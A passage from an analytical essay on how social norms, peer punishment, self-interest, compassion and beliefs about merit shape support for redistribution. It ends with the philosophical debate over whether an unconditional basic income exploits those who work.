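All of this assumes that people punish free riders. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter had students in sixteen cities play the four-player public-goods game in fixed groups. Players punished free riders in every city, but in some cities they also paid to punish people who had given as much as the punisher or more. In a few cities, they punished these generous players about as heavily as free riders. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from about 18 of 20 tokens in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens. In several cities, punishing generous players cancelled out any gain in cooperation.

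Revenge is one likely motive for punishing generous players. A free rider who loses tokens can guess that high contributors took them, and can retaliate in the next round without knowing who was responsible. Some players may also resent anyone whose generosity makes them look stingy. Herrmann and his colleagues found more punishment of generous players in countries with a weaker rule of law and weaker norms against things like tax evasion and fare dodging. Data from sixteen groups of students can't settle whether bad institutions lead people to punish generosity or whether such punishment undermines institutions. Still, the experiment makes it hard to generalize the famous results from Zurich to all people.

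*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) changed the public-goods game so that contributing did the group no good. In one version, each unit contributed returned a quarter of a unit to each of the four players, so the group broke even. In the other, it returned a fifth, so the group lost 0.2 units for each unit contributed. Players had 30 units in each of 20 rounds and could contribute up to 20 per round. Half the groups could also pay 1 unit to deduct 3 from another player.

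| Average contribution per round | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Group breaks even | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Group loses | 0.7 | 3.4 |

Nearly three-quarters of the players who could punish did so at least once, mostly against low contributors, who were wasting the least. In the losing version, the extra contributions cost each player about 11 units over the whole game. The fines destroyed more, about 39 units per player in the first 19 rounds, because groups handed out an average of 39 penalty points and each point destroyed 4 units. But a few groups account for much of this loss, and half the groups handed out 12 points or fewer.

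Abbink and colleagues tested whether the punishers were enforcing a shared norm by showing the losing game to 115 other students and asking how appropriate each contribution was. They paid students for matching the most common answer, so the students had to report what they thought others believed. More than half rated giving nothing, the only choice that didn't waste money, as very inappropriate. Students who saw a group with more punishment condemned that choice more strongly. This might mean that seeing punishment strengthens a norm, but those groups may also have differed in other ways.

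The players' behaviour makes some sense as generosity, though it is wasteful. Someone who puts a unit into the losing pot gives up 0.8, while the three other people gain 0.2 each, or 0.6 in total. People who have learned that they ought to contribute seem to do so without working out whether it helps. Some players may have misunderstood the game, since confusion also increases giving in the ordinary version, though all of them had to pass a quiz first.

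The results also fall well short of showing that punishment can sustain "anything else". Punishment brought contributions to 17 of 20 tokens in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, but only to between 3 and 6 here. The two designs differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people enforce a useful norm much more vigorously than a wasteful one.

### Do close-knit groups find good norms?

Neighbours have decades to discover that their norm is a bad one, not the hour that anonymous students have in a laboratory. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson thought that neighbours generally use this time well. In *Order Without Law* (1991), he studied how ranchers and farmers in Shasta County, California, handled disputes over straying cattle. In parts of the county the law didn't make the owner of the cattle pay for the damage. The owners paid anyway, or repaired the fence, because a good neighbour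 was supposed to control his animals. People kept a rough mental account of favours and injuries and let small debts stand. They responded to a persistent offender with gossip, then threats, and occasionally violence against his animals, but they hardly ever sued, and many of them were wrong about what the law was.

Ellickson hypothesised from this that close-knit groups develop norms that maximise the total welfare their members get from everyday dealings with one another. He called a group close-knit if informal power is widely spread among its members and they can easily learn who did what. The cattle norm fits the hypothesis, since a rancher can usually keep a cow in more cheaply than all his neighbours can keep it out.

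Ellickson also applied the idea to nineteenth-century whalers, who had to decide who owned a whale that two ships had chased. For slow right whales, a crew owned the animal only while it was fastened to their boat. Sperm whales are faster and fight harder, and for them the crew that planted the first harpoon kept its claim as long as it stayed in pursuit. This second rule rewarded planting the first harpoon, which was the harder part of the job. It would have been wasteful for right whales because it would have encouraged crews to harpoon animals they couldn't hold. But neither rule limited the total catch, and the whalers depleted the stocks they depended on.

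Eric Posner, another legal scholar, attacked the hypothesis in "Law, Economics, and Inefficient Norms" (1996) and in his book *Law and Social Norms* (2000). One of his objections is that norms lag behind events. A village has no legislature to repeal a custom, so a practice that once made sense, such as swift revenge where no sheriff would come, can outlive the conditions that justified it. Another is that norms can harm outsiders. The more close-knit a group is, the better it can run a cartel or keep newcomers out. This doesn't contradict Ellickson, who counted only the members' welfare, but it means a norm can pass his test and still do harm overall.

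Posner's most interesting objection is that people often follow norms to show what sort of partner they would make. Suppose a lasting business relationship is worth 10 to a patient person and 4 to an impatient one who will soon cheat and leave. If partners are expected to give an opening gift that costs 5, only patient people will give it, so the gift sorts the reliable from the unreliable whether the recipient values it at 5 or at nothing. A useless gift wastes 5 each time, but the custom is just as stable as one of giving useful gifts, because the sorting depends only on the expense to the giver. Duels and lavish weddings may have lasted for this reason. The information is worth some of that waste, but nothing ensures that a group will settle on the least wasteful signal.

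Posner seems to have the stronger general argument, because Ellickson never identified a process that would reliably move a group from a bad norm to a good one. Ellickson's examples are also open to the suspicion that an ingenious observer can find some efficiency in almost any surviving custom. His hypothesis is more plausible as a claim about the conditions that favour good norms. Neighbours who are roughly equal, who will deal with each other for years, and who are sometimes the victim and sometimes the culprit have good reason to prefer rules that suit everyone. A rancher whose cow gets out this spring may find someone else's cow in his garden in the autumn. "Honour" killings are common knowledge in the communities that practise them, but the women who are killed had little say in the norm. Singh and his colleagues similarly argue that rules follow the balance of power.

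### Taxing the winners in a model

A norm of redistribution could raise welfare or lower it. Several teams have added a simple tax to the standard games, and it is easy to read too much into their results.

*Local Wealth Redistribution Promotes Cooperation in Multiagent Systems* (Pinheiro and Santos, 2018) models a tax on the part of any payoff above a threshold, with the proceeds divided equally among a chosen set of other players, the beneficiaries. Suppose the tax takes 80 per cent of anything above 0.5 and gives it to the other player in Han and colleagues' game, where a cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. The cheat pays 1.2 and keeps 0.8, while the victim ends with 0.2. The cheat now does worse than by cooperating, which would have brought 1. Like the fine, the tax removes the gain from cheating, but it destroys nothing, because it moves 1.2 units from one player to the other and leaves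 the pair's total at 1.

Pinheiro and Santos then placed 1,000 players in a network with an average of four neighbours each, where players copied those who did well. Sharing taxes among a player's direct neighbours produced cooperation under temptations that had previously led almost everyone to cheat. Cooperation fell drastically when the money went to randomly chosen players instead, and it also fell as the money was shared more widely, with neighbours of neighbours and beyond. Adding more tax brackets made little difference.

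Pei, Wang and Du (2016), in *Effects of income redistribution on the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games*, had already found something similar on a simulated grid of 10,000 players who contributed to public goods in groups of five. When each group pooled part of its income, cooperation spread. Pooling within a group shrinks the cheats' lead over the cooperators in that group but leaves groups of cooperators richer than groups of cheats, so neighbouring players copy the cooperators. When the whole population pooled part of its income, the gap between groups shrank as well, and cooperation declined as the tax rose, collapsing past a certain rate.

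The proposal for a basic income comes from *Group-level selection avoids the tragedy of the commons* (Hintze, Staudacher and colleagues, 2020). Despite the title, the groups in the model don't compete. Five people play a public-goods game in which each gives 1 unit or nothing to a pot, which is multiplied and divided equally. They then pool part of their gains and divide that equally too. Suppose the pot quadruples. A player who gives 1 unit gets back 0.8, a loss of 0.2, so would rather not give. But the gift makes the group 3 units richer. If players pool half their gains, the giver bears only half of the private loss, 0.1, and receives a fifth of the other half of the group's gain, 0.3. The player now gains 0.2 by giving.

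The general condition is that the pot must grow by a factor of more than 1 + *ik*, where *i* is the share of gains that players keep for themselves and *k* is the number of other players. Hintze and colleagues report that cooperation was universal once players kept less than half, and conclude that high taxes and an equal payout, perhaps a basic income tied to the size of the economy, could encourage cooperation without punishment. But the threshold of one-half comes from simulating only pots that at least tripled. With five players, the formula gives one-half for a pot that triples. If the pot only doubled, players would have to pool more than three-quarters of their gains.

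The formula requires contributions to grow much more in large groups. In a town of 1,000 people who keep half their gains, a contribution would have to grow more than 500-fold before the contributor gained from it. In a country of ten million, it would have to grow about five-million-fold. Each person's share of a national pool is so small that they have almost no reason to contribute. Hintze and colleagues' mathematics therefore counts against their proposal at the scale where governments would carry it out, and Pei and colleagues' simulations of population-wide pooling support the same conclusion.

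Those simulations also give opponents of the welfare state little support. Within any one group in these games, the person with the highest income is always a cheat, so a tax on income is a tax on cheating. Real tax offices mostly tax wages, which can discourage work. If an extra day's work pays 100 and a worker needs at least 60 to think it worth the effort, she will work if she is untaxed but stay at home if the tax is 50 per cent. None of the models includes this choice or anyone who is ill or out of work, and the tax revenue in them is never spent on a school or a court.

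The players can't refuse or evade the tax, and collecting it is free. Pinheiro and Santos acknowledge that an outside authority imposes their scheme, and that someone would have to deal with people who let others pay. They suggest that rational agents would accept it if they had to choose a society without knowing their own place in it, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls. That may be a good reason to support redistribution, but actual taxpayers know roughly what their place in society is, and many still vote for it.

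## Why people support or oppose redistribution

Many people who vote for redistribution stand to gain from it. High earners pull the average income well above what the person in the middle earns, so more than half the population usually earns less than the average. Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, used this fact to build a theory in which every voter is purely self-interested.

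### Voting for one's own pocket

In their model, the government taxes everyone's earnings at the same rate and divides the money equally among everyone, including people who don't work, so the grant is in effect a basic income. Suppose three people earn 10, 20 and 90, and the tax is 25 per cent. It raises 30, so each person gets a grant of 10, and their incomes become 17.5, 25 and 77.5. The middle voter gains 5. The poorest voter wants a tax at least as high as the middle voter does, and the richest wants none, so no other rate can win a majority against the one the middle voter prefers.

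If people worked just as hard whatever the tax, the middle voter would choose 100 per cent, which would give everyone 40. Meltzer and Richard's answer is that higher taxes make people work less, and that voters know this. Each extra point of tax takes a hundredth of the middle voter's earnings and adds something to the grant, but it adds less and less as people cut their hours. The best rate for the middle voter is the one at which the loss equals the gain:

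*m* + *t* × *s* = *y*

Here *m* is average earnings, *t* is the tax rate, *y* is the middle voter's earnings, and *s*, which is negative, is the rate at which average earnings change as the tax rises. Suppose everyone earns a quarter of 1 per cent less whenever the share of pay they keep falls by 1 per cent. The middle voter in the example then wants a tax of about 67 per cent. If everyone instead earns half of 1 per cent less, the middle voter wants a tax of 50 per cent.

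A voter with average earnings wants no tax, since the grant would only return the money they paid in, and everyone would work less. The amount of redistribution therefore depends on who can vote. When governments dropped property requirements for voting, the decisive voter became poorer, and Meltzer and Richard note that public pensions grew afterwards in most countries. Redistribution should also grow when the incomes of the rich rise relative to everyone else's. If the top income in the example rises from 90 to 150, the same 25 per cent tax funds a grant of 15, and the middle voter ends with 30.

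That last prediction has held up poorly. *Goodbye to Meltzer-Richard*, an analysis of 589 country-years in affluent democracies between 1963 and 2019, links redistribution directly to which parties are in government. *Demand for Redistribution in the Age of Inequality* gives little reason to expect ambitious policies against rising inequality unless public attitudes become much more egalitarian.

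Poorer people may have reasons not to ask for more redistribution. *Value in equality* (2025), a brief from the International Panel on Social Progress, calls the evidence mixed on whether they hold back because they expect to become rich. An experiment gave only limited support to the idea that they expect the wealth of the rich to trickle down. Telling people how unequal their country is lowers their trust in government, but restoring that trust does not make them want more redistribution.

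### Insurance, and the weak pull of income

Self-interest can also lead people with average incomes to support redistribution, because they don't know what they will earn in ten years. Suppose a woman has an even chance of earning 10 or 70, in a country where the average is 40. With a 25 per cent tax and a grant of 10, she would end up with 17.5 or 62.5. Her average income is still 40, but she has more to live on if she earns little. If she fears poverty more than she wants wealth, she will vote for the tax, for the same reason that a household buys fire insurance. The economist Hal Varian analysed this motive in 1980.

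In *What Explains Preferences for Redistribution?*, Bonnet, Ciani and colleagues (2024) tested these ideas in Germany, Italy, Japan, Slovenia, the United Kingdom and the United States. People moved sliders to set tax rates for the richest 1 per cent, the next 9 per cent, the next 40 per cent and the poorest half. The rates had to raise about as much as a flat tax of 25 per cent, so people could choose who paid but not how much the state spent. The researchers calculated how far each choice would lower the country's Gini index, which is 0 when all incomes are equal and 100 when one person has everything. The average choice would lower it by about 5 points.

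The richest fifth of people wanted a reduction only half a point smaller than the poorest fifth did. This gap shrank to about 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from chance, after the researchers accounted for people's dislike of risk and how they expected their finances to change over the next year. People who disliked risk wanted more redistribution, as the insurance motive implies, and people who expected to become more secure wanted less. *Politics of Envy?* (Neerdaels, Blatz and Crusius, 2026) also reports a weak link between income and support for redistribution in three surveys of Americans and Germans. The correlations lay between −0.16 and −0.20, so income accounted for at most 4 per cent of the differences in support between people.

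Self-interest could still be important despite these results, because a person's interests include future risks and family members. But Bonnet's team could explain only 8 per cent of the variation in people's choices, even when they combined all their measures of interests, beliefs and generosity with age, education and country.

### Compassion and envy

Some evolutionary psychologists think that voters respond to tax policy with emotions that evolved for dealing with neighbours. *Support for redistribution is shaped by compassion, envy, and self-interest* (Sznycer, Lopez Seal and colleagues, 2017) suggests that the mind treats redistribution as an interaction among three people: a needy person, a better-off person and oneself. Among foragers, people lost little by giving spare food to a hungry neighbour, who might help them later, so selection favoured compassion. Where people compete for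 rank, a person benefits from a rival's loss even without receiving anything, so selection could also have favoured envy.

The research comprised 13 studies with 6,024 people. In the United States, India, the United Kingdom and Israel, compassion, envy and expected personal gain each predicted support for redistribution independently of the other two. Someone more compassionate than about five-sixths of the population would typically support redistribution more than someone of average compassion, by 0.28 to 0.39 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers spread. The equivalent figures were 0.18 to 0.30 for expected gain and 0.10 to 0.14 for envy.

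Only compassion reliably predicted whether people had given money, food or other help to the poor in the past year. To test for envy, the researchers asked people to choose between two policies. One raised taxes on the wealthy by 10 per cent and gave money to the poor. The other raised them by 50 per cent but gave the poor only half as much as the first, because the wealthy would earn less. Between 14 and 18 per cent of people preferred the second policy, and envy was the only reliable predictor of that choice.

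Most of these studies used questionnaires that people filled in at one sitting, so their evidence about causes is limited. The compassion scale included the item "I sympathize with the homeless", and the redistribution scale asked whether the government should raise taxes to help the poor. Some of the correlation between the two scales comes from the similarity of their questions. People may also expect to gain from a policy because they already like it.

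The theory's claim about envy has been the hardest to replicate. Lin and Bates (2020), in *Who supports redistribution?*, repeated the study with 206 British people and again found that compassion and self-interest had effects, but envy in general did not. They then separated benign envy, which motivates people to improve themselves, from malicious envy, the wish that others would lose what they have. In two further samples, malicious envy had a small effect (0.13 and 0.15), while benign envy had none in the sample that tested it first.

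### Beliefs about merit

Sznycer's team also reported that valuing fairness did not predict support for redistribution. They tested two kinds of fairness: applying the same rules to everyone and dividing a windfall evenly. Neither is the idea that people should get what they have earned, which is probably what many voters mean by fairness.

In *Free to choose*, Lin and Bates (2022) tested that idea on 902 people, using a questionnaire based on the partner-choice theory of fairness. One item was "Those who have contributed more should receive more". People who agreed with such statements supported redistribution less, even after the researchers controlled for compassion, malicious envy and self-interest. The effect was −0.14 in one sample and −0.16 in the other. This shows that people differ in how much they value proportionate shares, but it doesn't show that competition for partners produced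 this preference.

Neerdaels, Blatz and Crusius go further and argue that beliefs about merit drive support for redistribution and envy does not. They ran three surveys and an experiment with 4,171 people in total. In the surveys, people who thought that hard work generally pays off supported redistribution less, while malicious envy made almost no difference. But envy hardly predicted support even before the researchers accounted for beliefs about merit, so there was almost no link between the two for those beliefs to explain.

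In the experiment, 794 Americans imagined living in a village where someone called Alex was among the richest people. Half of them also read that Alex had always worked hard and that everyone agreed the success was deserved. Average support for taking money from people like Alex was 2.96 on a five-point scale in this group, compared with 3.31 in the other. This is good evidence that beliefs about merit affect support, at least for taxing a particular person. But people who envied Alex more also supported taxing people like Alex more, by 0.32 points for each extra point of envy, or 0.19 after allowing for whether they thought Alex deserved the money. The claim in the paper's title that envy does not drive support is therefore too strong. Envy seems to play a part in some settings, though usually a smaller one than compassion or beliefs about merit.

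Bonnet's team also found that the best predictor of support for redistribution was a belief about fairness, namely whether society offers enough opportunities to get ahead. People who thought it does wanted less redistribution. The link was strong in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, but negligible in Italy, Japan and Slovenia. A psychological mechanism shared by all humans may still produce different politics in different countries.

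Part of the disagreement may come from treating support for redistribution as a single attitude. In *The Two Faces of Support for Redistribution in Colombia*, García-Sánchez, Castillo and colleagues (2022) found that Colombians' opinions on taxing the wealthy and on helping people in need were separate dimensions. *Fairness and Tax Morale in Developing Countries* describes a similar view from the political scientists Charlotte Cavaillé and Kris-Stella Trump. They argue that people's views on taking from the rich depend on whether they expect to benefit, while views on giving to the poor depend on empathy and a sense of kinship with the recipients. Someone could therefore be generous to the poor and reluctant to tax the rich. In Bonnet's data, people who gave more money to a stranger in an experiment wanted slightly less progressive taxes.

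### Who deserves help?

Most people want to know why the poor are poor before they help. The political scientist Michael Bang Petersen argues that this habit is ancient. Petersen, Sznycer and colleagues (2012), in *Who Deserves Help?*, suggest that foragers insured one another by sharing food, and that compassion and anger evolved to regulate this sharing. A hunter who came home with nothing had often been unlucky, and feeding him was worthwhile because he could return the favor, unlike someone who never hunted. Petersen (2014), in *Social Welfare and Evolved Intuitions about Helping*, describes the resulting rule of thumb, which is to support help for welfare recipients who seem to be trying to get by on their own and strongly oppose it for those who seem lazy.

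Petersen and Lene Aarøe tested the rule in the United States and Denmark, which have very different welfare states. They asked people about a man on social welfare. When they gave no other details, Danes were more generous than Americans. They told other people either that he had always worked until an injury stopped him and wanted to go back, or that he was healthy, had never had a regular job and was not motivated to find one. LSE's *Just two statements can make Americans and Scandinavians agree about social welfare* (2014) reports that the difference between the countries then vanished. People in both reacted strongly against the lazy man. Danes and Americans seem to share a rule but imagine different recipients when given no description. This fits an evolved psychology, but both countries are also wealthy societies organised around paid work, which might teach the same rule.

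People also follow the rule with their own money. *Deservingness heuristics drive redistributive choices, but weights on recipient effort vary* describes an experiment in which participants could transfer money they had earned to a recipient. When participants had clear information about the recipient's effort, most responded to both need and effort, but they differed in how much weight they gave effort.

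The rule can misdirect help. According to *Need, Compassion, and Support for Social Welfare*, a report on four studies, people who have suffered a sudden misfortune attract more compassion than others who are poorer. A manager whose income has dropped from 60,000 to 20,000 may get more sympathy than a cleaner who has always lived on 12,000. People can also judge others' effort by prejudice instead of knowledge. García-Sánchez and colleagues cite research in which Americans supported redistribution less when they pictured the recipients as African American and attached negative stereotypes to them.

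Christina Fong, Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis applied strong reciprocity to attitudes towards redistribution in their 2006 chapter "Strong Reciprocity and the Welfare State". They cited a 1998 American survey in which roughly a quarter of people in households earning over $150,000 wanted heavy taxes on the rich, while about a third of the poorest people with no hope of doing better opposed such taxes. Beliefs about whether poverty comes from bad luck or lack of effort explained these answers better than income did. Fong, Bowles and Gintis concluded that voters often oppose welfare because they resent paying people who could contribute and choose not to, as players in a public-goods game resent free riders, rather than out of selfishness. They advised egalitarians to design programmes that reward effort and insure people against bad luck.

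### A payment that asks no questions

A basic income is designed to go to everyone regardless of effort, including injured workers, healthy people who do not want a job, and millionaires. If Petersen is right, voters should find the lack of a work requirement hard to accept.

Polls only partly support this. In 2016 and 2017 the European Social Survey measured support in 23 countries for a tax-funded basic income that would cover essential living costs and replace many other benefits. Support ranged from about a third in Norway and Switzerland to about four-fifths in Lithuania, and tended to be higher in poorer countries with less generous welfare states. In a 2020 Pew Research Center poll, 45 per cent of Americans favoured paying every adult $1,000 a month and 54 per cent opposed it, but about two-thirds of adults under 30 were in favour.

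Judgements about effort don't fully explain people's views of a universal monthly payment, because majorities would then reject it everywhere, and they don't. One possible reason is that everyone gets the payment, so the question of who deserves it may not come up. People who hear about a free monthly payment may also not think much about the taxes that fund it.

In June 2016 Switzerland held the first national referendum on an unconditional basic income. According to Prochazka (2026), in *How basic income became impossible to ignore*, 23.1 per cent voted for it, more than half a million people. Campaigners had suggested 2,500 francs a month for each adult, but the text fixed neither the amount nor the taxes to pay for it. A voter in the middle of the income scale therefore couldn't work out whether she would gain, as the voter in Meltzer and Richard's model does. She might have voted no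 because she disliked paying idle people, feared for existing benefits or expected higher taxes, and the result doesn't show which.

Voters accept some forms of unconditional payment. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents, rich and poor alike, a yearly dividend from its oil fund, and politicians find it risky to cut. Residents tend to see the dividend as their share of something they own, so people seldom ask whether they have earned it.

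### What the powerful gain from welfare

Voters' motives can't fully explain welfare institutions, because some are older than democracy, and some came from rulers who wanted to keep their power. Ordinary people may reason in a similar way. PsyPost's *Evolutionary motives of fear and coercion shape political views on wealth redistribution* describes a later study by Lin and Bates in which fear of conflict predicted support for government transfers, which is consistent with people supporting transfers to appease potential aggressors.

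Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, introduced sickness insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884, and old-age and disability pensions in 1889. He had banned socialist organisations in 1878, and he openly wanted to win workers' loyalty to the state. The laws had little success in this, and in 1890 the Social Democrats won about a fifth of the vote, more than any other party. The insurance nevertheless outlasted Bismarck, the monarchy and two world wars.

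The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson first argued in a 2000 article, "Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?", that elites gave workers the vote to prevent revolution. Suppose workers earn 10 a year and can credibly threaten to revolt in only one year out of five. The elite pays them an extra 10 in those years and nothing in the others, so they average 12 a year. If a revolution would bring them 15 a year, these occasional payments won't prevent it. Workers won't believe a promise of steady payments either, because the elite will have no reason to keep it once the danger has passed. Giving workers the vote solves this problem by letting them set taxes even in quiet years. In Meltzer and Richard's terms, the elite makes a poorer person the decisive voter to avoid losing everything. Acemoglu and Robinson add that where workers are well organised all the time, as they were in Germany,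 the threat is constant, and the elite can prevent revolt with benefits and keep its hold on power.

Rulers have also needed healthy soldiers. After the Boer War, in which the British army had rejected many volunteers as unfit, Parliament allowed local authorities to provide school meals in 1906. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), a study of two centuries of taxation in twenty countries, the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that governments raised taxes on the rich most sharply when they conscripted millions of men for war. The top rate of American income tax rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage think the decisive argument was that if the state conscripted poor men to fight, fairness required it to tax the rich more heavily. On this account, war mattered because it gave ordinary people a claim that others accepted, as well as a threat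 they could make. Scheve and Stasavage doubt that such taxes will return, since modern armies no longer need millions of men.

Elite interest explains when some reforms happened better than it explains how generous they are today. If *Goodbye to Meltzer-Richard* is right, the generosity of social policy has depended heavily on which parties voters elect, even in rich countries where revolution has not been a serious threat for decades.

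### If rulers need workers less

If governments built welfare states partly because they needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers, they might let those welfare states decay once that need ends. Two works from 2025 apply this reasoning to artificial intelligence. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that states and markets serve people reasonably well in part because they can't run without them. If AI systems do most of the work, a government can collect its revenue from the companies that own them and use machines for policing and defence. Citizens would still vote, but officials would have less to lose by ignoring them, and institutions could drift away from people's needs without anyone intending it. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares such a state to one funded by oil, whose rulers have less reason to educate their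 people or keep them content.

Meltzer and Richard's model implies the opposite. Suppose AI takes over all the work in the three-person example, so that two people earn nothing and the owner of the machines earns 990. A tax of only 5 per cent would pay each person 16.5, which is more than the poorest used to earn by working. The middle voter, with no earnings to lose, would want whatever rate raised the most money. Both arguments may be sound on their own assumptions, but they differ over whether voting still affects policy when voters can no longer strike, fight or withhold taxes.

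Pensioners are some evidence that the vote can protect people whose work is not needed. Most have stopped working, yet governments protect their benefits because pensioners vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to become pensioners themselves, and that governments respect elections partly because those workers would not tolerate anything else. Nobody has yet observed a democracy in which hardly anyone's work is needed.

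The comparison with oil is also disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that oil had not generally made them more authoritarian. Michael Ross found in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that it had hindered democracy since about 1980. Norway grew rich on oil and kept a generous welfare state, but it was already a stable democracy when the oil was found. If Norway is a fair guide, the institutions a country has before the money arrives matter a great deal, which is a reason to settle the rules for sharing AI's profits early.

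Voters might see people who lose their jobs to AI as deserving help, at least at first, because the loss is sudden and not their fault. In a 2018 Gallup poll, 48 per cent of Americans supported a basic income for workers displaced by AI. These workers' children may get less sympathy if they have never had a job, unless people stop judging effort by whether someone works.

In January 2026 the British investment minister, Jason Stockwood, said that some form of basic income might be needed to help workers whose industries AI displaces. Elon Musk has long predicted a "universal high income" from AI, without saying who would have to pay it. Prochazka observes that governments and technology companies now use "basic income" for very different policies, and that one sovereign state, the Marshall Islands, already pays its people a recurring income. In late 2025 it began paying every resident citizen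 about $200 a quarter from a trust fund that the United States helped to finance.

A fund of this kind doesn't depend on the recipients' labour, and it is harder to withdraw than a politician's promise, but a government can still cut the payments. In 2016 Alaska's governor, facing a budget deficit after oil prices fell, cut the dividend roughly in half, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he was entitled to do so.

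## Basic income and the duty to contribute

Many voters object to paying a healthy adult who doesn't want a job. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether that objection is justified, and their standard example is a surfer who chooses not to work.

John Rawls held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the people who have least, and he measured what people have by an index of income, wealth and other goods that are useful whatever one's aims. The economist Richard Musgrave pointed out in 1974 that the index left out leisure. If two people could earn the same salary but one surfs instead of working, the surfer has less income, so the theory seemed to require the worker to support him. Rawls answered in *The priority of right and ideas of the good* (1988) that "those who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves". He proposed adding leisure to the index.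 Someone unwilling to work has a standard working day of extra leisure, say eight hours, and Rawls would count those hours as equal to all the indexed goods of the least advantaged. The surfer would then already have his share in the form of leisure.

The social theorist Jon Elster was blunter. In a 1986 sentence that Karl Widerquist, a philosopher who defends basic income, quotes in *Who Exploits Who*, Elster wrote that "it is unfair for able-bodied people to live off the labor of others". White (1997), in *Liberal Equality, Exploitation, and the Case for an Unconditional Basic Income*, set out the version that most later writers discuss. It rests on a principle of reciprocity, that people who share in what a society produces owe it a productive contribution if they can make one. A basic income would let some citizens free-ride on the others and so exploit them. The argument runs:

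1. People who are able to work, but choose to live off others' work, treat those others unfairly.
2. A basic income large enough to live on lets people do this.
3. A policy that lets people do this is unjust.
4. So a basic income large enough to live on is unjust.

Some people who do not oppose the welfare state also argue this way. Widerquist, in *Does She Exploit or Doesn't She?*, lists among the objectors the economist Edmund Phelps, who wanted the state to subsidise low wages, and the philosopher David Gauthier, who thought that rules of justice must benefit everyone they bind. Widerquist distinguishes them from people who reject all transfers.

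It is less obvious why living off others' work is unfair. One answer is that the surfer accepts a benefit and fails to repay it. But Lister (2020), in *Reconsidering the reciprocity objection to unconditional basic income*, points out that if this were the whole complaint, people could ask to give up the payment and be excused from contributing. The failure of private insurance markets is the usual reason for making social insurance compulsory, but it would not justify the generous support for the poor that egalitarians want. Lister concludes that the objection works only if reciprocity limits what people owe one another. On that view, the surfer hasn't stolen anything, but others have a duty to share only with people who are willing to do their part, and he isn't.

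### Shares of what nobody made

Hardly anyone denies that a large enough basic income would let people live as the surfer does. In *Why Surfers Should Be Fed*, the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs (1991) denied that the surfer would be living off other people's work. He thinks justice requires providing for surfers too, because it requires real freedom for everyone, meaning both the legal right to do what one might want to do and the resources to do it (the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014). He argues that because nobody made the land or the minerals under it, each person has an equal claim to them.

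Van Parijs illustrates this with two characters, Crazy, who loves to work, and Lazy, who doesn't. Suppose they share an island and own four plots of land each. A plot yields one sack of grain a year to whoever works it. Lazy would work two plots and live on two sacks. Crazy would like to work all eight, so she rents his four for half of what she grows on them. She ends with six sacks, two more than she could grow on her own land, and he gets two sacks without working. Both prefer this to no deal. A basic income funded by a land tax would have the same effect, since people who use more than their share would compensate people who use less.

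The philosopher Gijs van Donselaar thinks that Lazy still exploits Crazy. By his definition, one person exploits another if the first is better off, and the second worse off, than each would have been without the other. Crazy would have had eight sacks for the same work if Lazy had not been there, and Lazy would have had to work for his two sacks if he had been alone.

Widerquist replies that van Donselaar's conclusions depend mostly on two-person examples with very particular preferences, and that work requirements can cause exploitation too. To see how, suppose Crazy owns all eight plots and Lazy can eat only by working for her. She has him work four plots and pays him two sacks. On his own he would have got two sacks by working two plots, so he is worse off than if she didn't exist. She would hire him only if that suited her better than working alone, so she is better off than if he didn't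 exist. By van Donselaar's definition, she now exploits him. Either of them can therefore count as the exploiter, depending on who owns the land, and who should own it was the original question.

In *Should Surfers Own the Fruits of Paradise?*, Allègre accepts equal shares but argues that they only give people the right to use natural resources, not to give them up for money or collect the proceeds. Lazy could farm his four plots but couldn't charge rent for them. This seems a stronger objection than van Donselaar's, because it doesn't rely on imagining that one of the two doesn't exist. But most people in an industrial country have no plot to farm, so the right would be worthless to them unless the state offered something instead, such as a guaranteed job.

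The size of the payment is a bigger problem for Van Parijs. A basic income justified in this way can't exceed what the unearned assets bring in, and he didn't think land and inheritances would bring in enough, so he counted jobs as unearned assets too. Suppose a job pays 100 a day and an unemployed person would gladly do it for 60. The worker then gets 40 a day more than it takes to get the work done, and Van Parijs would tax this 40 as income from the job, a scarce asset that belongs to everyone.

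White concluded that the appeal to external assets doesn't reconcile a substantial basic income with reciprocity. According to the Citizen's Income Trust's review of his book *The Civic Minimum* (2003), he grants that part of many people's pay is a windfall of this kind, but answers that output still requires work. This is a good answer, because if everyone claimed a share of the windfall and nobody took the job, there would be no windfall to share. Land, by contrast, is there whether or not anybody works. The argument from unearned assets is therefore convincing for something like Alaska's oil dividend, but much less so for an income that people could live on.

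Van Parijs himself wants most people to work. He would combine the basic income with a public ethos that favours work, because more work raises more money for the basic income at a given tax rate. Birnbaum (2011), in *Should surfers be ostracized?*, disputes this combination because the liberal case for a basic income is that it gives people more freedom to choose how to live, including with little paid work.

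### Carers, heirs and honest claimants

Many people without a job contribute a lot. A woman who gives up her job to look after a father with dementia does work that the state might otherwise have to pay for, yet a rule that helped only job-seekers would deny her support as if she contributed nothing. The reciprocity principle requires a contribution but not a paid job, so the objector can count her care. In 1996 the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a "participation income" on these lines, for people who work, study, volunteer or care for others. A basic income would pay the carer and the surfer the same. Unpaid care is a good reason not to tie support to paid jobs, but it doesn't justify paying the surfer.

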